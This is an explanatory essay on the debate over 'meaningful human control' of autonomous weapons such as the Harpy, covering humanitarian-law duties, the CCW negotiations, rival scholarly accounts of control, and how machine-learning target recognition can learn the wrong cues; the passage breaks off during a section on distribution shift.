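# Meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons and the UK's "context-appropriate human involvement" standard

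## Autonomous weapons and the law that governs attacks

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, has been in service since 1980, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts more than twenty other states that have adopted it. Most autonomous weapons fire at missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are largely absent. But *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes military interest in a wider range of targets and settings, with AI built into more of the process.

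Governments have argued since 2013 about what role people must play in such attacks. Many states and campaigners demand "meaningful human control", while the United Kingdom's policy since June 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases are hard to judge without knowing what happens in an attack and what the law already requires of the people who order one.

### From finding an object to striking it

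Under NATO's procedure for planned attacks, which Sari lays out in detail, a target such as an enemy air-defence radar must pass several checks before anyone fires at it. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approves the kinds of target that commanders may consider. Analysts find the radar in imagery or intercepted signals, determine its location, work out what it does for the enemy and add it to a list of candidates. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and recent. At validation, reviewers decide whether the radar is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow a strike. Planners then match it to a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and rank it against other targets. Just before firing, the unit assigned the task must still confirm that its target is the radar on the list, a check NATO calls positive identification.

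If the radar switches on unexpectedly while aircraft are overhead, there is no time for that. Staff use a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, and afterwards exploit and assess. They detect the object, locate it, follow it, choose a response and get it approved, strike, and examine the result. They apply much the same criteria as before, but less formally and often with less information.

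Machines can already do much of this work. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, runs image-recognition software over drone video and satellite pictures to detect and classify objects. Before generating an alert, Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a particular address. Militaries also reportedly use AI to rank targets. Judging whether intelligence is credible has proved much harder to automate.

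Sari judges that no existing system covers the whole chain, and that a weapon in flight is the least likely place for such a system because it carries a fraction of the computing power and data available at a headquarters. The usual counterexample is the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which a UN panel reported had been used in Libya in 2020 with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone itself developed or validated targets.

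A weapon can carry out only the last steps of the sequence by itself. The Israeli-made Harpy is a loitering munition, meaning that it flies over an area and waits for a target to appear. People choose the area and the library of hostile radar signals. Once launched, the Harpy searches for emissions, compares each with the library and attacks a match without anyone confirming the choice. In the example above, people would have approved "radars of this type, in this area", and the weapon would have found a particular radar and attacked it because it matched. It is therefore incomplete to say either that the machine "chooses its own targets", since people chose the category, or that a human "chose the target", since nobody picked that particular radar.

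### What the user does not know

The stored radar signal in the Harpy is a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. A profile can also be a heat signature, the outline of a vehicle, or a speed and direction of travel. It describes a type of object, and it works only as well as it matches the military objects the user wants to hit. According to the ICRC, a weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one triggered by utility trucks that soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

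The profile describes a type of radar, so the person who launches a Harpy does not choose an individual one. The weapon strikes whichever matching radar it detects transmitting in the search area. The user may therefore not know at launch which object the weapon will hit, exactly where, or when.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes this as a change in when people decide to use force. Because the surroundings help to trigger the weapon, people can decide much earlier, based on assumptions about later conditions. This also makes the weapons attractive, because they keep working when the enemy cuts communications and can react faster than a person. The user faces far more uncertainty with a munition that searches a city district for hours than with a ship's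 gun switched on for ten minutes against incoming missiles.

### Three kinds of system, and the "loop"

An autonomous weapon is a machine that both finds the individual target and applies the force. Public debate tends to confuse these weapons with remotely piloted aircraft and decision-support systems, neither of which does both. The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft sits elsewhere, but a person still watches the target, picks it and releases the weapon. A decision-support system, such as Maven or Habsora, is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve and cannot fire anything.

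Some weapons are harder to classify. A guided missile steers itself after launch, but towards a target that a person has already chosen, and this kind of navigation or homing does not make it autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Sari points out that if the user widens the missile's search so that it may lock on to any vehicle of a given class in an area, it starts to become an autonomous weapon. The ICRC counts landmines that their victims set off as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas Sari sees no target selection in a device that merely reacts to whatever touches it.

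Older terms classify weapons by the human's role. With a person "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. With a person "on the loop", it attacks by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody intervenes once the weapon is running.

These labels are a poor guide to the quality of a decision because they describe where a person sits in the sequence, not what the person knows, how much time there is, or whether refusing is a real option. An officer who approves a computer's suggestion after a few seconds, having seen little more than a score, is in the loop. Sari notes that automation can reduce an operator's role to this kind of confirmation. A naval officer who sets a Phalanx to automatic over empty sea is only on the loop, yet probably has a far better idea of what the gun will hit. American usage stretches "in the loop"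 further. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) puts "fire and forget" missiles in the "human in the loop" class because a person selected the target, regardless of what that person can do after launch. Since somebody always decides to activate a weapon, every weapon could be said to have a human in some loop.

### The Geneva talks and their 2026 text

The main forum for these arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a minority can hold up a decision.

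In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. Despite its name, the group is a forum where government delegations negotiate, and it is open to all parties. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the parties deliberately left open whether it would be a binding treaty. From 2024 the Dutch chair led the work through successive drafts known as the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

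The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes paragraph 25. The paragraph describes such a system as a set of weapons and other components, "operating together", that is "capable" of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it, both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

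Diplomats call this a characterisation, which commits them to less than a definition would, and its terms remain in dispute. The qualifier "lethal" is odd. Boulanin and colleagues had argued in 2021 that it is misleading, because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and a weapon that only wounds or destroys raises the same legal problems. Paragraph 25 describes the subject of the talks without placing a duty on anyone. The duties appear elsewhere, with the requirement of human judgement and control in paragraph 36 of the draft that the ICRC discussed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

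### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

States agreed in 2019 that existing international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. *Out of the loop*, an article on these weapons by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, describes this law as a balance between a state's interest in fighting effectively and the interest in limiting harm. The rules that matter most here are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Their core is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the Protocol.

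The principle of distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at a farmer's tractor. Fighters who are surrendering, or whose wounds have left them defenceless, are also protected.

The proportionality rule in Article 51 applies even when the target is lawful. It prohibits any attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, a commander may not bring down an apartment block full of civilians to kill one sentry on the roof.

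Article 57 requires those responsible for an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. For example, a crew planning to strike a bus that carried troops in the morning must call off the strike if it learns that the bus is now carrying civilians.

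The bus example shows why a target profile is an awkward way to apply these rules. A warship is a military objective by nature, and it will very probably still be one in an hour. A bus is a military objective only while the enemy is using it for military purposes, and its outline is the same either way. People are even harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and another about to shoulder one, whose movements may look much alike in sensor data.

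The ICRC concludes that the user must assess, at activation, every strike the weapon could make over the whole area and period in which it is active. In practice, that is possible only if both are tightly limited. Sari thinks this assessment cannot fulfil the whole duty. Article 57 requires verification of the actual object under attack, and nobody knows at activation which object that will be, so part of the duty cannot be fulfilled until the weapon has found a potential target. The proportionality assessment depends on a verified target, so it cannot be completed before then either. Sari's reading seems closer to the wording of the rule, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that either a person remains able to act after launch or a machine carries out part of a check that the law requires. The ICRC rejects the second possibility.

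*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The ICRC wants a new treaty, partly because states disagree about what the present law requires. The treaty would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restrict the rest.

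### Legal review, and whom the law binds

Long before any attack, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an anti-tank weapon, for example, would want to know whether it also fires at tractors. They can answer only if they can predict how the weapon behaves, which is difficult when its software learns. The ICRC holds that a change in how the weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review. A review covers only normal or expected use, and it cannot establish that a particular strike would be lawful.

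Article 36 is the name of a campaign group as well as a treaty article. The group is a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and a prominent advocate of "meaningful human control". In writing about autonomous weapons, "Article 36" can therefore mean either the organisation or the legal obligation, depending on the context.

All these duties fall on people and states. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A munition does not plan or decide, and it cannot break the law or stand trial. If a Harpy destroys a civilian transmitter, the legal questions concern the commander who launched it, the staff who set the area and the signal library, and the state that approved the weapon for service.

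Boulanin and colleagues concluded that IHL gives no general answer on what type and degree of human involvement compliance requires, so it does not settle whether a person must make every judgement in an attack. They found two views among states and experts. One is that the law governs only effects, so a military may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. The other is that the law also requires humans to do the evaluating.

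## What makes human control meaningful

If the law requires people to make the evaluations in an attack, there must be a standard for how much evaluation is enough. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt at one. Under this standard, people must keep enough knowledge, time and power over each attack for the decision to be theirs. People who accept the standard still disagree about what satisfies it, and the same weapon can pass under one of the main accounts and fail under another.

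### A complaint about British policy

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that finds a possible target and reports it to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

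Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise, which implicitly ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but thought the doctrine note cast doubt on it. The group also wanted the government to explain what "human control" meant. Somebody always sets some of a mission's parameters, but the group did not think that alone was enough. It asked for a commitment to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set out minimum requirements for it. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, the mission's aim and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

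The words "over individual attacks" are important. Article 36 accepted that one attack may hit several objects, but held that control is no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need separate consideration. Others soon dropped those words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, noted that "meaningful human control" could now refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. A state can control a weapon system by testing it, guarding it and restricting who may launch it, and still know little about what a given launch will hit.

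### The 2016 elements and what they exclude

Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, developed the idea in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, the organisation's background paper for the April 2016 meeting in Geneva. He starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not have control in any real sense.

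Control depends partly on the technology, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. This means that people can forecast how a weapon will respond, that it does not fail in dangerous ways, and that its ordinary users can understand it. Roff and Moyes add, in their companion paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that designers should have the practical user in mind, not an ideal user in a laboratory.

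Human control requires the user to have accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the surroundings, as well as good technology. A radar-seeking munition may work perfectly and still fall outside human control if the commander does not know who else in the area operates a similar radar. Moyes argues that a larger area and a longer search always mean less control when the surroundings are equally complex. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's purpose may change after launch.

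The next element is timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. This rules out pressing a button by reflex or launching on outdated information. It is less clear whether it also rules out a weapon that nobody can stop. Moyes writes only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary" when a system operates for longer. Moyes's paper with Roff is looser, allowing the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human" and "timely" to mean picoseconds. This is too loose, because no person can judge anything in that time. An automatic cut-off that fast may be an excellent safety device, but it belongs under reliable technology.

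The last element is accountability, which requires that someone face consequences and that accountability extend beyond the commander to the people who built the weapon, maintained it or supplied the information.

Moyes connects this to the legal idea of an "attack". The duties to verify a target and weigh civilian harm apply to each attack, so much depends on how much a military can count as a single attack. If a weapon strikes several armoured vehicles in a small area that the commander knows well, most people would accept one legal assessment for the whole group. But if the same vehicles are spread over a larger area, the commander knows less about what surrounds each of them, and at some point one assessment can no longer meaningfully cover them all. Moyes admits that neither the law nor the list of elements fixes that point.

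### Starting from weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) based their account of meaningful human control on weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, was written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They thought some campaigners were asking for a kind of control that had rarely or never existed in war. Their main example was a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons. It required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back.

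In one thought experiment, a person in a room presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range is in a superficially similar position, since everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers and there may be only seconds to decide. Unlike the person in the room, the pilot understands the missile and the wider situation, and can judge whether the shot is lawful.

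From such cases they drew three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the staff who selected it, and each of them is responsible for their own part. Control can also be meaningful when no one is able to recall the weapon.

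This account is much easier for a military to accept because it ensures that familiar weapons meet the standard. But it assumes that present practice involves enough control. Roff and Moyes rightly treat that as an open question, since a practice may have escaped criticism only because the weapons were rare or used far from civilians.

Horowitz and Scharre also left open the legal status of meaningful human control. It might be only a principle for designing and using weapons that helps armed forces obey existing rules. Or it might be an additional rule, which would make a weapon illegal if people lacked meaningful control over it, even if the weapon could meet every existing requirement.

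### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approached the problem through moral responsibility. They borrowed a theory from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which its users act, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

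One proposed condition for meaningful human control, called tracking, is that the whole system, including its people and machines, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A single correct result is not enough, because the condition also covers how the system would respond in other circumstances, an idea taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, if the users want to spare children, the system must be able to detect any children at the target and change its behaviour, without reporting children when there are none.

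In one example, an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could likewise pass its trials by responding to something that happened to accompany enemy vehicles on the test range.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits exactly but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is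 then outside meaningful human control.

This means that careful planning can be enough, provided that commanders understand the weapon. Nobody has to make a decision close to the moment of attack, although the robotics scholar Peter Asaro had insisted that someone must. Control also does not guarantee decent conduct, since on this account a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is fully in control of it and fully to blame.

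The second result shows a difficulty with tracking. The weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, but it would fail if measured against the reasons in the laws of war. The paper acknowledges that people can agree on the condition and still dispute whether a system meets it, because they disagree about whose reasons count.

### Roles for the person and levels of control

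In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles. The first is to act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction before it leads to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm. The second is to preserve the legal conditions for holding someone responsible if an attack by the weapon breaks the law. The third is to act as a moral agent, making the decisions that affect other people's lives, bodies and property.

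How much control these roles require depends on the circumstances, so Amoroso and Tamburrini rejected any single formula. They adapted computer scientist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale and proposed where each level might be acceptable.

| Level | Who does what | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, by default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere, by default |
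| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Targets that people chose during planning; people or crewed targets in places without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | Purely defensive systems, such as those that intercept rockets |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement after activation | No exception proposed |

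Levels 3 and 4 are exceptions that states would have to agree internationally and write down as "if–then" rules. For example, if a weapon only intercepts incoming rockets, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. The rules would take account of the mission, the place and the weapon's capabilities. Loitering, learned decision-making and operating in swarms all make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict, so they favour levels 1 and 2.

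A level describes only the division of labour between human and machine. The person who approves targets at level 3 could still be merely pressing a button when a light comes on. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require training that prevents operators from trusting the machine blindly, and a design that lets them understand the data and learn why the machine proposes a target.

### The Harpy under each account

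The Harpy, which attacks any radar signal that matches its library, shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a commander launches one for an hour and nobody can recall it. It searches a stretch of desert where no civilians live and which the commander's staff have watched for days.

Horowitz and Scharre would have little reason to object, provided that the weapon is well tested and the commander well trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could also accept it, because the weapon takes account of every morally relevant fact that is likely to arise. It probably satisfies Article 36's elements, since the search is short and the commander knows the area. Amoroso and Tamburrini would refuse an offensive, loitering weapon at level 5, even where the area is empty. States could agree on an exception for deserts, but an individual commander could not make one.

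If the search were in a town, where the enemy may park a radar van beside a clinic, all four accounts would probably reject the launch, though for different reasons. On Horowitz and Scharre's account, the commander does not know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful. Excellent intelligence could solve that problem by showing that every matching radar is well away from civilians and will stay there for the hour. The same intelligence would not so easily satisfy the tracking condition, because the Harpy would still strike the van if it moved next to the clinic, and the condition covers that possibility even if the van never moves.

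Finally, suppose engineers add a video link and an operator who can abort the final dive. The operator and the munition together can now respond to the clinic, so tracking becomes possible if the operator has time to see the clinic and abort. The change also better satisfies the 2016 elements. Horowitz and Scharre never required such a change. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object, because they accept a mere veto only for defensive systems.

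The accounts therefore disagree about whether a good decision before launch can replace a person who is able to act afterwards. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, argues firmly that it cannot. He recognises that the actual Harpy has built-in limits of time and area, but he thinks it still lacks meaningful human control because it apparently cannot switch itself off, or always be switched off remotely, when people unexpectedly come near the radar. He also makes a point about design that the other accounts largely miss. If an operator can hand target selection to the software by flicking a switch, human control is less meaningful even while the operator has it, because it is so easy to give away under pressure.

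### Why people want control at all

One reason for human control is to keep conduct lawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could not match a competent and conscientious soldier until researchers had solved some profound problems in AI and robotics. They also pointed to tests in which learning systems made bizarre mistakes that a human would easily notice. This argument weakens as the technology improves.

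The group Article 36 argues for human control on grounds that do not depend on technical progress. It reasons that the law binds people, not machines, so a person is expected to judge each attack in the circumstances of the time. A machine that reacts to the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle only carries out a process whose results a commander has tried to anticipate. In its 2013 paper, the group went further and argued that the laws of war draw their authority from people who could break them and choose not to. On this view, replacing those choices with software changes the law itself, even if the number of violations stays the same.

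People also want someone to be responsible when things go wrong. Commanders may say they could not have foreseen what the weapon did, and engineers may say they did not choose to launch it. Several recent definitions of meaningful human control are based on this concern. Sehrawat (2025), in *Autonomous weapon systems and meaningful human control*, defines it by the degree to which people remain the agents of military force and morally responsible for it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of the concept, similarly treats control as meaningful only when it is effective enough for responsibility to rest with people.

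The third reason is dignity. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the Geneva delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), warned that machines would gain a power over life and death "previously reserved for humans". Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that a person facing an autonomous weapon loses the chance to appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side.

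*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, an article from 2025, finds the dignity argument unclear. If dignity is a worth that every human being has unconditionally, then no weapon can take it away. A more sensible complaint is that the weapon treats people as if they had no dignity, but this also applies to much of ordinary warfare. For example, nobody can appeal to the humanity of an artillery crew twenty kilometres away. The dignity argument is also far stronger against weapons that target people than against a Harpy over an empty desert, so it cannot by itself support a single requirement for all autonomous weapons.

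### What if the machine does less harm?

Some people care more about who gets hurt than about whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Enemark calls this approach outcome-focused and sets out the case for it. Humans have a poor record of respecting the rules of war, and many atrocities are driven by fear and anger, which machines don't feel. If machines wrongfully harmed fewer people, states would seem to have a duty to use them to protect potential victims. On this reasoning, insisting on human control could mean accepting civilian deaths to keep a person involved.

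Enemark first answers within the same way of thinking, arguing that fewer wrongful deaths in each attack need not mean fewer overall. Suppose, for illustration, that human crews wrongfully kill ten people in every hundred strikes and a machine kills five. If the machine makes force so quick and convenient that a state carries out three hundred strikes instead of one hundred, the total rises from ten to fifteen. Enemark is particularly worried that attack and counter-attack could become too fast for people to follow, making conflicts escalate more easily. He concedes that claims about future outcomes are hard to substantiate, a difficulty that applies to both sides.

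He also objects that the argument takes human frailty as its benchmark. If soldiers behaved worse in future, a worse machine would become acceptable. This objection is less persuasive, because a government could compare the machine with a fixed standard, such as the conduct of its best-trained troops.

His other answers are about agency. A camera can detect the shape of a rifle, but judging who is carrying it and why requires understanding the situation. Proportionality requires weighing human lives against military advantage, although the two have no common unit. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) restates the underlying claim that AI is inherently incapable of making moral decisions or bearing moral responsibility. Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept all of this and remain unpersuaded, because a civilian whom the machine spares is alive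 whether or not it exercised real judgement.

Mercy is harder for the outcome-focused side to dismiss. Soldiers sometimes decline to kill an enemy whom the law allows them to kill. A comparison that counts only wrongful harm leaves out this restraint, because the deaths it prevents would have been lawful. A machine could therefore cause no wrongful harm and still kill more people than the soldiers it replaced.

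If machines make mistakes that a person would easily notice, the proper comparison is between a machine alone and a machine checked by a capable person. The combination may do less harm than the machine or the person alone. That depends on whether human reviewers actually catch the errors, which must be settled by evidence rather than moral argument. If reviewers turned out to add only delay and mistakes of their own, concern for civilians would count against requiring their involvement in each strike, and supporters of the requirement would have to rest their case on responsibility, dignity and the nature of law.

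### Is "meaningful" an empty word?

Both sceptics and supporters of meaningful human control have complained that the term is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box". Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, recommends adopting the standard but calls it useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, argues that it has yet to provide a clear and enforceable rule. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 article, still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

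Writing for Article 36 in 2016, Moyes argued that the word "meaningful" marks a threshold, and that negotiators have to work out where it lies. He thought critics of the word missed this point, since "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until the threshold was defined. He preferred "meaningful" because it expresses a general principle, whereas "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning instead of something administrative or technical. Moyes and Roff add in their paper that the decision on where to draw the line will be political and not purely technical.

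The test of this defence is what the phrase "meaningful human control" rules out before any negotiation. It rules out a weapon that operates with no human control and a person who fires on a computer's cue without understanding. Lord Astor's plain "human control" did not clearly exclude the second, so "meaningful" adds something. It also indicates what an inspector should examine. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) merges the earlier accounts, which overlap considerably, into one framework built around awareness, the choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability.

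But the phrase does not settle hard cases, such as whether a commander should launch the Harpy over the desert or whether a veto is enough over the town. Other standards in the laws of war are also vague. No formula fixes when civilian harm becomes "excessive", for example, but that rule at least specifies that civilian harm must be compared with military advantage. "Meaningful" provides no such comparison until somebody specifies the elements of control and how much of each is necessary. The charge that the phrase is empty therefore holds for the weapons that states actually argue over, though not for the extreme cases. Moyes's defence is sound for a term at the start of a negotiation, but it would be a poor defence of a treaty that left the term undefined.

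Much recent writing on meaningful human control looks beyond the operator. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can exert control in various ways and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of those ways. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* uses the example of a strike that kills six noncombatants. It argues that asking only whether the operator had control is wrong, because designers and campaign planners also made decisions that mattered. In remarks for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the concept's originators insists that "control" means a set of processes and rules, not physical control of the weapon.

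This correction is useful, but if everyone from the programmer to the planner has a little control, it becomes easy to overlook that nobody knew enough about the strike itself. Article 36 anticipated this problem in its 2016 paper, arguing that although information may come from many people and systems, somebody eventually has to understand the aim, the weapon and the surroundings together to make an informed judgement.

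Others want to change the terminology. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Department of Defense should adopt meaningful human control in place of talk about "the loop". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes "mindful" human control, to put the human mind back at the centre of lethal decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing control with command. It describes it as seemingly paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy a control requirement.

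A Harpy confined to the desert still works when the enemy jams communications, which is a large part of the reason for having one, so there is no real paradox. The term "command" does not make the requirement easier to apply either. A commander who sends the same weapon over the town still has to know whether there is a clinic next to the radar, and somebody still has to decide whether knowing that an hour beforehand is good enough.

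## The information a decision needs

A commander considering sending a Harpy over the town has to find out about the clinic, and also whether anything besides an enemy radar could set the weapon off and what the explosion would do to the rest of the street. The answers come from different people, go out of date at different speeds, and inform different legal judgements.

### The weapon, the area and the effects

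The most important thing to know about the weapon is what fits its target profile. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper on legal review, asks which military objects match the profile, which other objects or people might also match it, and what could make the matching less reliable in a particular place. The ICRC adds that a user should know whether the sensors still work at night or in bad weather and how the enemy might jam or fool them. Similarly, a pilot with a laser-guided bomb needs to know how a smoke screen affects the laser.

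Nobody can direct a weapon at a military objective, as the principle of distinction requires, without knowing what will trigger it. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what else could trigger a strike carries out an indiscriminate attack. On that reasoning, the attack is indiscriminate even if the weapon hits a military objective such as a tank.

Knowledge of the area includes where the civilians are now, what people are using the buildings for, and whether anyone else operates equipment like the enemy's. This information goes out of date fastest. A commander needs it to meet the duty to verify a target, and to tell military objects from civilian ones when their status changes with their use, as with the troop-carrying bus. If doubt remains, Additional Protocol I presumes that a normally civilian object is still civilian, so a gap in the commander's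 knowledge counts against attacking.

The likely effects matter mainly for proportionality. The commander has to estimate how far blast and fragments will reach, who will be within that distance, and what else will stop working. Indirect harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable. For example, if the strike on the radar van would also cut the clinic's electricity, the commander has to count the patients expected to die as a result.

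The military advantage, the other side of the comparison, also changes. Destroying a radar may be very useful an hour before an air raid and of little use the day after. The ICRC accepts that a commander who launches loitering munitions against several radars, as part of one attack on an air-defence system, may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. Strikes that aren't connected in this way need separate assessments. For either kind of assessment, the commander has to know their own side's plans as well as the enemy's position.

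### A profile that nobody wrote

An engineer can compare a civilian airport radar's signal with the Harpy's library and work out whether the weapon would attack it. A machine-learning system has no such list. Engineers show the software thousands of labelled images, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Nobody writes down a definition of a tank, and the finished network doesn't contain one that a commander could read.

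*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, gives the example of software trained to recognise fighters with rifles. The software may instead have learned to pick out people holding anything long and thin, including a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Even once the fault was known, the engineers might be unable to find it inside the network. They would retrain the software on better data and hope for a better result.

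Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network can identify a vehicle without any image of the vehicle itself. The test used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been researchers' main benchmark for more than 25 years. Modern networks identify about 99% of the images correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

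This is the same fault as in the wolf classifier that had learned to detect snow, but in a standard military data set. It doesn't prove that a network trained on whole images ignores the vehicle. A network that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%, so either that information or the background is enough for a high score. Someone reading a test report therefore can't tell from a score of 99% which of the two the network used.

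### New places, new angles and new software

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between the data a model receives after deployment and the data used to train it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the weather, the other vehicles and the road layout are different. The problem is worse for a weapon because the enemy is trying to make its vehicles look like something else.

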